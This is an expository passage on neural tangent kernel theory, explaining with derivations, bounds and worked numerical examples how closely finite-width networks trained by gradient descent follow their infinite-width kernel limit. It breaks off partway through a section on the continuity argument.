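# How closely finite-width neural networks follow their infinite-width limit during gradient descent

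## Wide networks, gradient descent and the infinite-width limit

A neural network is a function built from many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match known labels on a set of examples. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly computes how the error changes with each weight and moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers it. The error is a non-convex function of the weights, and for most networks nobody can write down where gradient descent will lead. Very wide networks, which have many neurons in each layer, are an exception. As the width goes to infinity under a suitable scaling, training becomes a linear process with an exact solution. The network then behaves like a kernel method, which predicts the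 label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. Real networks have finite width, so their training departs from that solution at every step, and a body of theory that began in 2018 bounds the difference.

### One step of gradient descent

Two layers are enough to see the effect. The network takes an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates and has $m$ neurons:

$$f(x;\theta)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle).$$

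Here $\sigma$ is the activation, $w_j$ is the weight vector of neuron $j$, and $\theta$ contains all $md$ weights. The signs $b_j$ are fixed at $+1$ for half of the neurons and $-1$ for the other half. The output scale $\alpha$ is 1 unless stated otherwise. In *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) use this network as their worked example and draw each $w_j$ at random from the unit sphere. They also treat a variant in which neurons come in pairs with the same initial weights and opposite signs, so the untrained network outputs exactly zero everywhere. Without the pairing, its outputs are random and of order $\alpha$.

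With $n$ training examples $(x_i,y_i)$, the training loss is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\big)^2 .$$

Write $r_k$ for the residual at step $k$, the vector of outputs minus labels on the training set, and $J_k$ for the Jacobian, the $n\times md$ matrix of derivatives of the $n$ outputs with respect to the weights. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is then

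$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\frac{\eta}{n}J_k^{\top}r_k .$$

To see what this does to the outputs, expand the output at any input $x$ to first order in the weights:

$$f(x;\theta_{k+1})=f(x;\theta_k)-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_k(x,x_i)\,r_{k,i}+\text{remainder},\qquad K_k(x,x')=\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_k),\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_k)\rangle .$$

The function $K_k$ is the empirical tangent kernel, which measures how much a weight change that raises the output at $x_i$ also raises the output at $x$. On the training set it becomes the $n\times n$ matrix $K_k=J_kJ_k^{\top}$, and the residual satisfies $r_{k+1}\approx(I-\eta K_k/n)\,r_k$. Training is therefore nearly a linear recursion in the outputs, except that its matrix depends on the current weights.

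For the two-layer network with $\alpha=1$ the kernel is explicit:

$$K_k(x,x')=\langle x,x'\rangle\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sigma'(\langle w_j,x\rangle)\,\sigma'(\langle w_j,x'\rangle),$$

with the weights taken at step $k$. This is an average over neurons. At the start the neurons are independent random draws (half of them are, in the paired variant), so the law of large numbers pushes the average towards a fixed expectation, with fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt m$.

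The remainder also shrinks as the network gets wider. Suppose the second derivative of $\sigma$ is at most $B$ in absolute value and $x$ has length at most one. Then the remainder is at most $\frac{B}{2\sqrt m}\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2$. The length of the step does not grow with $m$, because it depends on the width only through the kernel, which is an average. The remainder is therefore of order $\eta^2/\sqrt m$, and it tends to zero as $m$ grows even if the learning rate is fixed. The argument requires a smooth activation, so it does not apply to ReLU, $\max(0,u)$, which has a kink at zero and needs a separate argument.

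As $\eta$ shrinks to zero with the training time $t=\eta k$ held fixed, the remainder vanishes and gradient descent becomes gradient flow, under which $\frac{d}{dt}r_t=-\frac1n K_t r_t$. Many proofs use the flow because differential equations are easier to handle than recursions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as an idealisation of small-step descent rather than a separate algorithm, since the same eigenvalues govern both, although results for discrete steps need extra conditions on the step size.

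### The linearised network

If the kernel never changed, the recursion would have an exact solution. A network with that property is easy to build. Take the first-order Taylor expansion of $f$ in its weights around their initial values,

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\,\theta-\theta_0\rangle ,$$

and train that instead. This linearised network is linear in the weights and still nonlinear in $x$. Its gradient is the same at every $\theta$, so its tangent kernel is $K_0$ throughout. When $K_0$ is invertible, summing a geometric series gives the residual and the output after $k$ steps:

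$$r^{\text{lin}}_k=\Big(I-\frac{\eta}{n} K_0\Big)^{k}r_0,\qquad f^{\text{lin}}_k(x)=f(x;\theta_0)-K_0(x,X)\,K_0^{-1}\Big[I-\Big(I-\frac{\eta}{n} K_0\Big)^{k}\Big]r_0 ,$$

where $K_0(x,X)$ is the row of kernel values between the new input $x$ and the $n$ training inputs. Nobody has to run the training to evaluate these formulas. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derived the continuous-time version, with the exponential $e^{-\eta K_0t}$ in place of the matrix power. They sum the loss over examples where the formulas above average it, which is why the factor $1/n$ is missing from theirs.

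The component of the residual along an eigenvector of $K_0$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $1-\eta\lambda/n$ at every step. All components shrink as long as $\eta<2n/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, and the component with the smallest eigenvalue shrinks most slowly. The eigenvalues can differ widely. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) computed the three largest for 512 images of handwritten digits, using a network of width 10,000. Divided by $n$, they were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The error along the leading direction, which is almost the constant function, therefore falls by a factor $e$ in about 22 units of training time, while the next two directions need about 930 and 1,280 units.

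As $k$ grows without bound the linearised output tends to

$$K_0(x,X)K_0^{-1}y+\big[f(x;\theta_0)-K_0(x,X)K_0^{-1}f(X;\theta_0)\big].$$

The first term is unregularised kernel regression on the labels $y$. The bracketed term comes from the random starting weights, and the paired initialisation makes it zero. Bartlett and colleagues point out that the linearised network's weights end at the point closest to $\theta_0$ that fits every label exactly. Theorists call training lazy when the real network stays close to its linearisation until training stops.

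### The kernel at infinite width

Jacot and colleagues proved two theorems about fully connected networks of any depth. One concerns the moment before training: as the hidden layers grow, the random kernel $K_0$ converges in probability to a deterministic limiting kernel $K_\infty$, which depends only on the activation, the depth and the variance of the initial weights. For the two-layer network above,

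$$K_\infty(x,x')=\langle x,x'\rangle\,\mathbb E_w\big[\sigma'(\langle w,x\rangle)\sigma'(\langle w,x'\rangle)\big].$$

The other theorem concerns training by gradient flow. If the activation has a bounded second derivative, the kernel at time $t$ also converges to $K_\infty$, uniformly over any fixed interval $[0,T]$, because individual weights move less in wider networks. The proof requires the total size of the training signal over the interval to stay bounded. This holds for squared error because the residual never grows under the flow. In the limit, the outputs therefore follow the linear equation $\frac{d}{dt}r_t=-\frac1nK_\infty r_t$. Jacot and colleagues also showed that $K_\infty$ is positive definite for inputs on the unit sphere when the network has at least two layers and the activation is not a polynomial. Its smallest eigenvalue on a training set of distinct points, $\lambda_{\min}$,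 is then positive, so the limiting network fits the labels exactly.

These theorems give no rate of convergence, so they can't be used to judge whether a width of 500 is large. They also take the layer widths to infinity one after another, which no real network does. The paper's experiments give a first indication of how finite networks behave. They used depth-4 networks of widths 500 and 10,000, trained for 200 steps at learning rate 1 from ten random starts each. At width 10,000 the kernel hardly changed. At width 500 it varied more between starts and grew during training. In a further test, the narrower networks seemed to converge faster than the wide ones, probably because a larger kernel acts like a larger learning rate. A finite network can therefore learn either faster or slower than its infinite-width limit.

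All of this depends on the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the sum. With this factor, each neuron moves by about $1/\sqrt m$ and the effect on the output is scaled by another $1/\sqrt m$, so $m$ neurons together change the output by an amount of order one. If the factor is $1/m$ instead, which amounts to setting $\alpha=\alpha_0/\sqrt m$, and training is sped up by a factor $m$ to compensate, each neuron has to move by an amount of order one. The kernel then changes during training, and the infinite-width limit becomes a nonlinear equation for the distribution of neurons. Bartlett and colleagues compare the movement of the first-layer weights with their initial size. Under $1/\sqrt m$ the ratio is at most a multiple of $\sqrt{n/(md)}$, the square root of the load (samples per first-layer weight). Under $1/m$ it lies between multiples of $\sqrt{d/n}$ and $\sqrt{n/d}$ at any width. Huang and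 Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, state that a kernel that does not evolve cannot describe feature learning, the adaptation of a network's internal representations to its data. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, connects the two scalings with a single "richness" parameter. At finite width, behaviour changes smoothly with this parameter, but in the infinite-width limit every setting short of the feature-learning endpoint is lazy.

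### What it means to track the limit

The claim that a wide network tracks its limit can mean several things, some much stronger than others. It may cover one fixed step, all steps up to a horizon, or all steps without end, with a single constant. The gap may be small at one chosen input, on average over the input distribution, or at the worst input in a whole region. A bound may hold with high probability over the random initialisation, or it may bound the average over initialisations, in which case rare bad draws count too. The network may be compared with its own linearisation, which keeps the random kernel $K_0$, or with the deterministic solution built from $K_\infty$.

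Two recent papers compare directly with $K_\infty$. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats deep networks with smooth activations, trained in discrete steps. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) treats ReLU networks under gradient flow and uses the strongest sense of tracking, in which a single bound covers all times and all inputs in a ball.

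| Result | Compared with | Steps | Inputs | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacot and colleagues | limiting kernel | up to a fixed time | any fixed input | tends to zero, no rate |
| Lee and colleagues | linearised network | all | any fixed input in the unit ball | $m^{-1/2}$ |
| Bartlett and colleagues | linearised network | all | root mean square | $\sqrt{n^2/(md)}+\sqrt{n^5/(md^4)}$ |
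| Zhou and colleagues | limiting kernel | step $k$, with $\eta k$ below about $n$ | root mean square | $(\eta k)^2\sqrt{d/m}$ |
| *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares* | limiting kernel | all | every input in a ball | $m^{-1/24}\sqrt{\ln m}$ |

The last column omits constants and, for Zhou and colleagues, also logarithms and a factor that grows exponentially with depth. The row for Lee and colleagues omits more than the others because they hold the training set fixed and include all dependence on $n$ in the constant.

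Going by these bounds, guaranteeing closeness in the strong sense takes much more width. Halving a bound of order $m^{-1/2}$ takes four times the width, while halving one of order $m^{-1/24}$ takes $2^{24}$ times the width, about 17 million, even ignoring the logarithm. Some of this difference is probably due to the ReLU rather than the uniformity requirement, since Zhou and colleagues contrast their own $m^{-1/2}$ rate for the initial kernel with rates like $m^{-1/6}$ in earlier work on deep ReLU networks. All of these bounds are upper limits, so the actual gaps may be smaller.

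The bound of Lee and colleagues holds for all steps because $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive, which makes the residual decay exponentially, along with the updates that could move the network away from its limit. Zhou and colleagues place no condition on $\lambda_{\min}$, which can be tiny when $n$ is large, but their bound grows like the square of the training time. The actual discrepancy need not grow with it. In their experiment, with inputs on the unit sphere in five dimensions and widths from 64 to 512, the discrepancy between the network and the limiting kernel solution fell during training after a short initial transient, and it was smaller in the wider networks.

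### Four parts of the gap

A finite network trained on real data differs from the ideal in more than its width. The cleanest ideal is an infinitely wide network that follows gradient flow on the whole population of examples. With the paired initialisation everything starts from zero, and the distance to that ideal splits into four differences:

$$f_k-u^{*}_{\eta k}=\underbrace{(f_k-f^{\text{lin}}_k)}_{\text{kernel movement}}+\underbrace{(f^{\text{lin}}_k-g_k)}_{\text{initial kernel}}+\underbrace{(g_k-u_{\eta k})}_{\text{step size}}+\underbrace{(u_{\eta k}-u^{*}_{\eta k})}_{\text{finite sample}} .$$

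Here $g_k$ is gradient descent with the limiting kernel on the $n$ training examples, $u_t$ is the corresponding gradient flow, and $u^{*}_t$ is the flow with the average over examples replaced by the population expectation.

Kernel movement is the error from treating $K_k$ as if it were still $K_0$. Under the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling it vanishes with width.

The initial-kernel term comes from the random draw of the weights, which leaves $K_0$ at a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$ from $K_\infty$. It is often the larger of the two width effects. Lee and colleagues found that finite networks follow the prediction from their own $K_0$ more closely than the prediction from $K_\infty$, and attributed this to the kernel moving by only about $1/m$ during training. Whether the initial distance between $K_0$ and $K_\infty$ is small depends on $\lambda_{\min}$. *Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural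 Representations* (2025) assumes that this distance is at most $\lambda_{\min}/2$, which guarantees that the finite network's smallest eigenvalue is at least half the limiting one.

The step-size term can be bounded without a probabilistic argument. Along an eigenvector of $K_\infty$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, let $a=\eta\lambda/n$. Gradient descent multiplies the residual by $(1-a)^k$ in $k$ steps, and gradient flow multiplies it by $e^{-ak}$. For $a$ between 0 and 1, these factors never differ by more than $a/2$. Zhou and colleagues set their learning rate so that $a=0.2$ in the direction where the residual shrinks fastest. In that direction, the two residuals differ most at the fifth step, by 4 per cent of the initial residual, and then converge. Reducing the learning rate would shrink this gap, but widening the network would not.

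The finite-sample term is the usual statistical error of learning from $n$ examples instead of the whole population. Width does nothing for it either.

Most papers bound only some of the four terms. Lee et al. and Bartlett et al. compare the network with its linearisation, so their theorems concern kernel movement. Zhou et al. cover kernel movement and the initial kernel. They run both the network and the kernel method in discrete steps on the same sample, so the other two terms do not arise.

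The size of these terms matters because kernel methods have a mature statistical theory, including sharp results on how many samples a given accuracy requires, while neural networks in general have no comparable theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, report a widespread belief among theorists that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. They call it the Discretization Hypothesis and note that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. For the kernel limit, a bound on the gap between finite and infinite networks turns this belief into a usable statement. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) describes explicit bounds of this kind as scarce. A small gap also does not make the kernel limit a good model of every network. Simon and colleagues observe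 that linearised networks often lead to overestimates of how much data a network needs, because they leave out feature learning.

Zhou and colleagues show how the transfer works. Measure a predictor by its excess risk, the expected squared error above the best achievable. If gradient descent with the limiting kernel has excess risk at most $R$ after $k$ steps, then the finite network has excess risk of order at most

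$$R+\frac{d(\eta k)^4\log^2 m}{m},$$

again up to a factor that depends on depth. The kernel guarantee carries over once the width is large enough for the second term to be no bigger than the first. In one standard case, where the target function lies in the class of functions the kernel can represent and nothing further is known about the kernel's spectrum, the best possible risk falls like $n^{-1/2}$ and the kernel method reaches it after about $\sqrt n$ steps. The second term is then small enough when $m$ is at least of order $d\,n^{5/2}$. For 1,000 samples in five dimensions that comes to roughly 160 million neurons per layer before constants and logarithms, against 512 in the widest network of their experiment.

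## How close the random starting point is to its limit

Before training, a finite network differs from its infinite-width limit in both its kernel and its output. The kernel $K_0$ is a random matrix near $K_\infty$ and gets closer to it as the width grows. The output is a random function that does not become smaller or less random with width.

### One entry of the kernel

Each entry of the two-layer kernel is an average over neurons. At step zero, with $\alpha=1$, it is

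$$K_0(x,x')=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m z_j,\qquad z_j=\langle x,x'\rangle\,\sigma'(\langle w_j,x\rangle)\,\sigma'(\langle w_j,x'\rangle).$$

The signs $b_j$ drop out because each is squared. Each $z_j$ depends only on the weights of a single neuron, so the $z_j$ are independent and identically distributed, with expectation $K_\infty(x,x')$.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far such an average strays. If $m$ independent variables each lie in an interval of length $R$, their average differs from its expectation by $s$ or more with probability at most $2\exp(-2ms^2/R^2)$. To use it here, assume that $|\sigma'|\le M$ everywhere and that inputs have length at most one. Each $z_j$ then lies between $-M^2$ and $M^2$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$

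$$|K_0(x,x')-K_\infty(x,x')|\le M^2\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}} .$$

The argument never differentiates $\sigma'$, so the kink in the ReLU causes no problem at this stage. For the ReLU, $\sigma'$ is 1 when the neuron is active on the input and 0 otherwise. Every $z_j$ is therefore either 0 or $\langle x,x'\rangle$, which halves the bound. The limit has the closed form $K_\infty(x,x')=\langle x,x'\rangle(\pi-\varphi)/2\pi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the inputs. For a unit-length input, $K_0(x,x)$ is the share of neurons active on $x$, with limit $1/2$ and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt m)$. With 1,000 neurons, the standard deviation is 0.016, and Hoeffding's inequality puts $K_0(x,x)$ within 0.051 of its limit with probability 0.99.

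If the output weights are trained too, the kernel includes a second average, over products $\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle)\sigma(\langle w_j,x'\rangle)$, and each $z_j$ is multiplied by $b_j^2$. With Gaussian $b_j$ these terms are unbounded, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance and allows exponentially decaying tails, still gives a deviation of order $1/\sqrt m$. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* obtains the same rate by bounding moments. For bounded $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, the expected $p$-th power of the deviation is at most a constant times $m^{-p/2}$, for every $p$.

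### From single entries to the smallest eigenvalue

Training depends on the whole $n\times n$ matrix. By symmetry it has $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries, and the probability that at least one of them strays is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. For the ReLU and unit-length inputs, this union bound gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\max_{i,l}|K_0(x_i,x_l)-K_\infty(x_i,x_l)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(n(n+1)/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

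Extending the guarantee to all entries loosens it only a little, because it depends on their number only through a logarithm. With 100 samples and 1,000 neurons, it goes from 0.051 for one entry to 0.083 for all of them.

The expensive step is the one from entries to the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. An $n\times n$ matrix whose entries are all at most $s$ in size can have operator norm $ns$, and it does when all the errors have the same sign. Without further information about the errors, the bound is therefore

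$$\|K_0-K_\infty\|\le n\sqrt{\frac{\log(n(n+1)/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

Weyl's inequality connects this norm to the eigenvalues. When one symmetric matrix replaces another, no eigenvalue, counted in order of size, moves by more than the operator norm of the difference. Hence

$$\lambda_{\min}(K_0)\ge\lambda_{\min}-\|K_0-K_\infty\| .$$

A deviation below $\lambda_{\min}$ keeps the random kernel invertible, and a deviation of at most $\lambda_{\min}/2$ keeps at least half of the slowest learning rate. The same inequality limits the largest eigenvalue to $\lambda_{\max}+\lambda_{\min}/2$, so the range of stable step sizes barely changes. Combined with the bound above, the half-eigenvalue condition holds once

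$$m\ge\frac{2n^2}{\lambda_{\min}^2}\log\frac{n(n+1)}{\delta}.$$

Du, Póczos and colleagues (2018) proved a lemma of this form for the ReLU network in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*. A width of order $(n^2/\lambda_{\min}^2)\log(n/\delta)$ keeps the initial deviation within $\lambda_{\min}/4$, so the smallest eigenvalue is at least three quarters of its limit. They allow only a quarter at initialization because the kernel also moves during training, and they reserve another quarter for that movement. They also showed that $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive for this network whenever no two training inputs are parallel.

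Even when $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive, it may be tiny. Lai, Xu and colleagues found in *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on R* (2023) that for one-dimensional inputs, $\lambda_{\min}$ is proportional to the smallest gap between any two inputs. If the $n$ inputs are evenly spaced, $\lambda_{\min}$ is therefore proportional to $1/n$, and a width requirement of the form $n^2/\lambda_{\min}^2$ grows like $n^4$.

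### What matrix concentration improves

The factor $n$ arises because the entrywise argument ignores how the errors fit together. Write $G$ for the matrix of inner products between training inputs and $S_j$ for the diagonal matrix with entries $\sigma'(\langle w_j,x_i\rangle)$. The kernel is then an average of independent random matrices, one per neuron:

$$K_0=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m S_jGS_j .$$

The matrix Bernstein inequality treats such an average directly. Suppose $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ are independent symmetric random matrices with mean zero and norm at most $L$, and let $v=\|\sum_j\mathbb E Z_j^2\|$. Then

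$$P\Big(\Big\|\frac1m\sum_j Z_j\Big\|\ge s\Big)\le 2n\exp\Big(-\frac{m^2s^2/2}{v+mLs/3}\Big).$$

For the ReLU, let $Z_j=S_jGS_j-K_\infty$. Then $L\le\|G\|$ and $v\le m\|G\|\|K_\infty\|$. Since $\|K_\infty\|\le\|G\|/2$, the deviation is at most about $\|G\|\sqrt{\log(2n/\delta)/m}$. This bound improves on the earlier one by replacing $n$ with $\|G\|$. For unit-length inputs spread evenly over many directions, with $n$ larger than $d$, $\|G\|$ is of order $n/d$. For inputs that nearly coincide, $\|G\|$ is close to $n$, so there is almost no improvement.

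Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, point out that even a sharp bound on $\|K_0-K_\infty\|$ is the wrong target, because the eigenvalues of $K_\infty$ live on very different scales. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, one eigenvalue is of order $n$, another $d$ are of order $n/d$, roughly $d^2/2$ are of order $n/d^2$, and so on down to a large group of order 1. An error that is negligible beside the largest eigenvalue can exceed the smallest many times over. They therefore measure the deviation relative to the limit, through

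$$\varepsilon=\big\|K_\infty^{-1/2}K_0K_\infty^{-1/2}-I\big\| .$$

If $\varepsilon\le1/2$, then $v^{\top}K_0v$ lies between $\tfrac12v^{\top}K_\infty v$ and $\tfrac32v^{\top}K_\infty v$ for every vector $v$, so each eigenvalue of $K_0$ lies between $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ times the corresponding eigenvalue of $K_\infty$.

Their proof applies matrix Bernstein to the rescaled summands $K_\infty^{-1/2}S_jGS_jK_\infty^{-1/2}-I$. For the ReLU these have norm at most $\|G\|/\lambda_{\min}$, and their squares sum to at most $m\|G\|/\lambda_{\min}$ in expectation. Setting $s=1/2$ shows that $\varepsilon$ stays below one half, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once

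$$m\ge\frac{28}{3}\,\frac{\|G\|}{\lambda_{\min}}\log\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

The smallest eigenvalue now appears to the first power instead of the second. Misiakiewicz and Montanari also cover activations whose derivative grows polynomially, by cutting off rare large values. This introduces extra logarithms, which they consider an artefact of the proof.

For inputs uniform on the sphere and $n$ at least of order $d$, their theorem shows that $\varepsilon$ is small once $md$ exceeds $n$ by a polylogarithmic factor. The bound depends on the load $n/(md)$ rather than the number of samples per neuron. With 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions, the condition $md\gg n$ requires a width well above 100, ignoring logarithms, whereas the entrywise bound requires a width above $n^2=10^8$. Only the logarithmic factors could be improved, because the Jacobian has only $md$ columns, which makes $K_0$ singular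 whenever $md<n$.

### A worked example

The table covers 100 unit-length inputs in at least 100 dimensions, with every pair at a 60-degree angle. For the ReLU, $K_\infty$ then has $1/2$ on the diagonal and $1/6$ elsewhere. Its smallest eigenvalue is $1/3$, its largest is 17, and $\|G\|=50.5$. The table gives the width that guarantees, with probability 0.99, that $\lambda_{\min}(K_0)$ is at least $1/6$, half its limiting value.

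| Argument | Sufficient width |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding for each entry, union bound, Weyl | 2,500,000 |
| Matrix Bernstein for $K_0-K_\infty$, Weyl | 610,000 |
| Matrix Bernstein relative to $K_\infty$ | 14,000 |
| Direct calculation for these inputs | 166 |

The last row uses the fact that all inner products between different inputs equal $1/2$. The kernel is therefore a positive semidefinite matrix plus half of a diagonal matrix, whose entries are the shares of neurons active on each input, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least half of the smallest share. Each share has expectation $1/2$ and only needs to stay above $1/3$. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the 100 inputs show that 166 neurons are enough for this.

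Weyl's inequality accounts for much of the difference. All 100 inputs share a common direction, so a neuron that is active on one tends to be active on the others, and the kernel's errors are largest along the constant vector, the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue. The error along that vector has a standard deviation of about $15/\sqrt m$. Keeping it below $1/6$ with probability 0.99 would take more than 50,000 neurons, although a few hundred are enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue safely above zero. A network can violate the condition $\|K_0-K_\infty\|\le\lambda_{\min}/2$ by a wide margin and still begin training with a well-conditioned kernel. The width requirements in the literature are sufficient conditions, and in this case the simplest of them is too large by a factor of about 15,000.

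### New inputs

Predictions at a new input $x$ also involve the row $K_0(x,X)$. For one fixed $x$, this adds $n$ entries to the union bound, which changes only the logarithm. A guarantee for all inputs in a region needs another argument, because a union bound cannot cover infinitely many points. For the ReLU, each entry depends on how many neurons are active on both inputs, and standard results on empirical averages bound the error by a multiple of $\sqrt{d/m}$ for all pairs of unit-length inputs at once. Covering all these inputs at initialisation therefore increases the bound by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ but doesn't change its rate in $m$.

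Lai and colleagues proved that the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network with biases and both layers trained converges uniformly over all pairs of inputs in a bounded region and all training times, but they gave no rate. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* gives a very slow rate, $m^{-1/24}$. The starting kernel is closer to its limit than this, so the slow rate must come from controlling the ReLU network during training or from slack in the proof.

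### The initial output stays random

Before training, the network's output is a sum over neurons, like a kernel entry, but with the prefactor $1/\sqrt m$ instead of $1/m$. The positive and negative signs cancel on average, so the sum's typical size grows as $\sqrt m$, and the prefactor offsets that growth. For the ReLU network of Du and colleagues, with standard Gaussian weights, random signs and a unit-length input, the variance of the output is $1/2$ at every width. Fixing half the signs at $+1$ and half at $-1$ lowers the variance to 0.34, again at every width.

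By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as $m$ grows, and their distribution approaches its limit at a rate of $1/\sqrt m$ in a suitable distance. Only the distribution converges, so two very wide networks with different random seeds still start from different functions, and neither function is close to zero.

The network's initial output $f_0$ affects any comparison with the limiting kernel. If one trains with $K_\infty$ from zero output and again from $f_0$, the two predictions on the training set $X$ differ by $(I-\eta K_\infty/n)^kf_0(X)$ after $k$ steps, which goes to zero as training continues. At a new input $x$, the difference tends to $f_0(x)-K_\infty(x,X)K_\infty^{-1}f_0(X)$, which is generally not zero and has the same typical size at every width. So if the reference solution starts from zero and the network does not, a gap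 of order one remains at new inputs, however wide the network is and however long it trains.

One remedy is to start the limiting dynamics from the same $f_0$. Write $A_k(K)=K^{-1}[I-(I-\eta K/n)^k]$. The linearised network and the limiting solution then differ by

$$f_k^{\text{lin}}(x)-g_k(x)=\big[K_\infty(x,X)A_k(K_\infty)-K_0(x,X)A_k(K_0)\big]r_0 ,$$

where $g_k$ now starts from $f_0$. The random function has cancelled, and everything that remains is a difference between kernels, which concentration controls. The reference solution is still random, but its randomness is the network's own.

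The other remedy is the paired initialisation, which removes the random function from the network itself. With each neuron written next to its twin of opposite sign, the network is

$$f(x;\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m/2}\big[\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle)-\sigma(\langle w_j',x\rangle)\big],\qquad w_j'=w_j\ \text{at step }0.$$

The two neurons in each pair cancel at the start, but the network can still learn because their opposite output signs give them opposite gradients. If $w_j$ moves by $\delta_j$ in the first step, $w_j'$ moves by $-\delta_j$, and for a smooth activation the output becomes approximately $\frac{2}{\sqrt m}\sum_j\sigma'(\langle w_j,x\rangle)\langle\delta_j,x\rangle$. The limiting kernel is unchanged because the signs enter it squared. Lai and colleagues use the same construction in a network whose output weights and biases are also trained. They copy each neuron's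 input weights and bias and reverse the sign of its output weight.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that pairing doubles the number of neurons. A paired network of width $m$ contains only $m/2$ independent draws, so its kernel deviates from the limit by $\sqrt2$ times as much, and every width in the table above must double to compensate. Training the difference $f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0)$ avoids this doubling because it keeps all $m$ draws independent. The difference also starts at zero and has the same Jacobian as the original network, but computing it requires a frozen copy of the initial weights. Both methods become more useful as the output scale $\alpha$ grows, because $\alpha$ also multiplies the random initial function.

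### Depth

In a deep network, the sampling errors of successive layers multiply. Consider a fully connected ReLU network with $m$ neurons in each hidden layer and Gaussian weights of variance $2/m$, the usual choice for keeping signals at a stable size. Each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by $\frac2m\sum_i\max(0,g_i)^2$, where the $g_i$ are independent standard Gaussians. This factor has mean 1 and variance $5/m$. The product of these factors over $H$ layers has mean 1 and mean square $(1+5/m)^H\approx e^{5H/m}$.

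Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the tangent kernel inherits this growth. For a ReLU network of depth $H$ and equal hidden widths $m$,

$$\frac{\mathbb E[K_0(x,x)^2]}{(\mathbb E[K_0(x,x)])^2}\asymp e^{5H/m},$$

where $\asymp$ means that the ratio lies between two constant multiples of the right-hand side, apart from a correction that vanishes with $H/m^2$. The standard deviation of the kernel, relative to its mean, is therefore exponential in the ratio of depth to width. At depth 50, the exponential is about 12 for width 100 and about 1.3 for width 1,000. The theorem does not specify the constants, so these figures show how fast the fluctuations grow rather than their exact size.

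If $H$ and $m$ go to infinity together at a fixed ratio, $K_0$ does not converge to a deterministic matrix. This does not happen in the convergence theorem of Jacot and colleagues, where the depth is fixed and $H/m$ therefore goes to zero. When the hidden widths differ, the sum of their reciprocals replaces $H/m$, so a single narrow layer can keep $K_0$ from concentrating even if the other layers are wide. For example, one layer of width 10 adds as much to the sum as 100 layers of width 1,000.

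Depth also affects how quickly training changes the kernel. Hanin and Nica computed the average change in $K_0(x,x)$ after one gradient step on the single example $x$. Divided by the kernel's mean and the learning rate, this change is of order $\frac{H^2}{md}e^{5H/m}$. It falls like $1/m$ when the depth and input dimension are fixed. When depth, width and input dimension are all comparable, the change is of the same order as the kernel itself. Hanin and Nica conjecture that between these cases, with $H/m$ small but not zero, a network may be stable enough to train and still learn features from its data. Their theorems cover only the diagonal kernel entries of fully connected ReLU networks, and they note that typical convolutional networks are much wider than deep.

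## Why the weights and the kernel barely move

Concentration places the kernel near its limit at step zero, but gradient descent then changes the weights and therefore the kernel. For the limit to describe a trained network, the kernel has to stay close to $K_0$ throughout training. The kernel changes little if the weights move little. The weights move little if the error disappears quickly, because the gradient is proportional to the error. The error disappears quickly if the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero, which it does if the kernel changes little. This reasoning looks circular, but since 2018 several groups have made it into a proof using a continuity (or bootstrap) argument, a standard device from analysis.

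### The continuity argument

Let $R$ be a radius small enough that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at least a fixed fraction of its initial value (a half in some proofs, a quarter in others) anywhere within distance $R$ of the initial weights $\theta_0$. As long as the weights stay in this ball, every component of the residual shrinks at a guaranteed exponential rate. The weights move at a speed proportional to the residual, so the distance they cover is at most the integral of a decaying exponential, which is finite even over unlimited time. Call this distance $R'$, and suppose the network is wide enough that $R'<R$.

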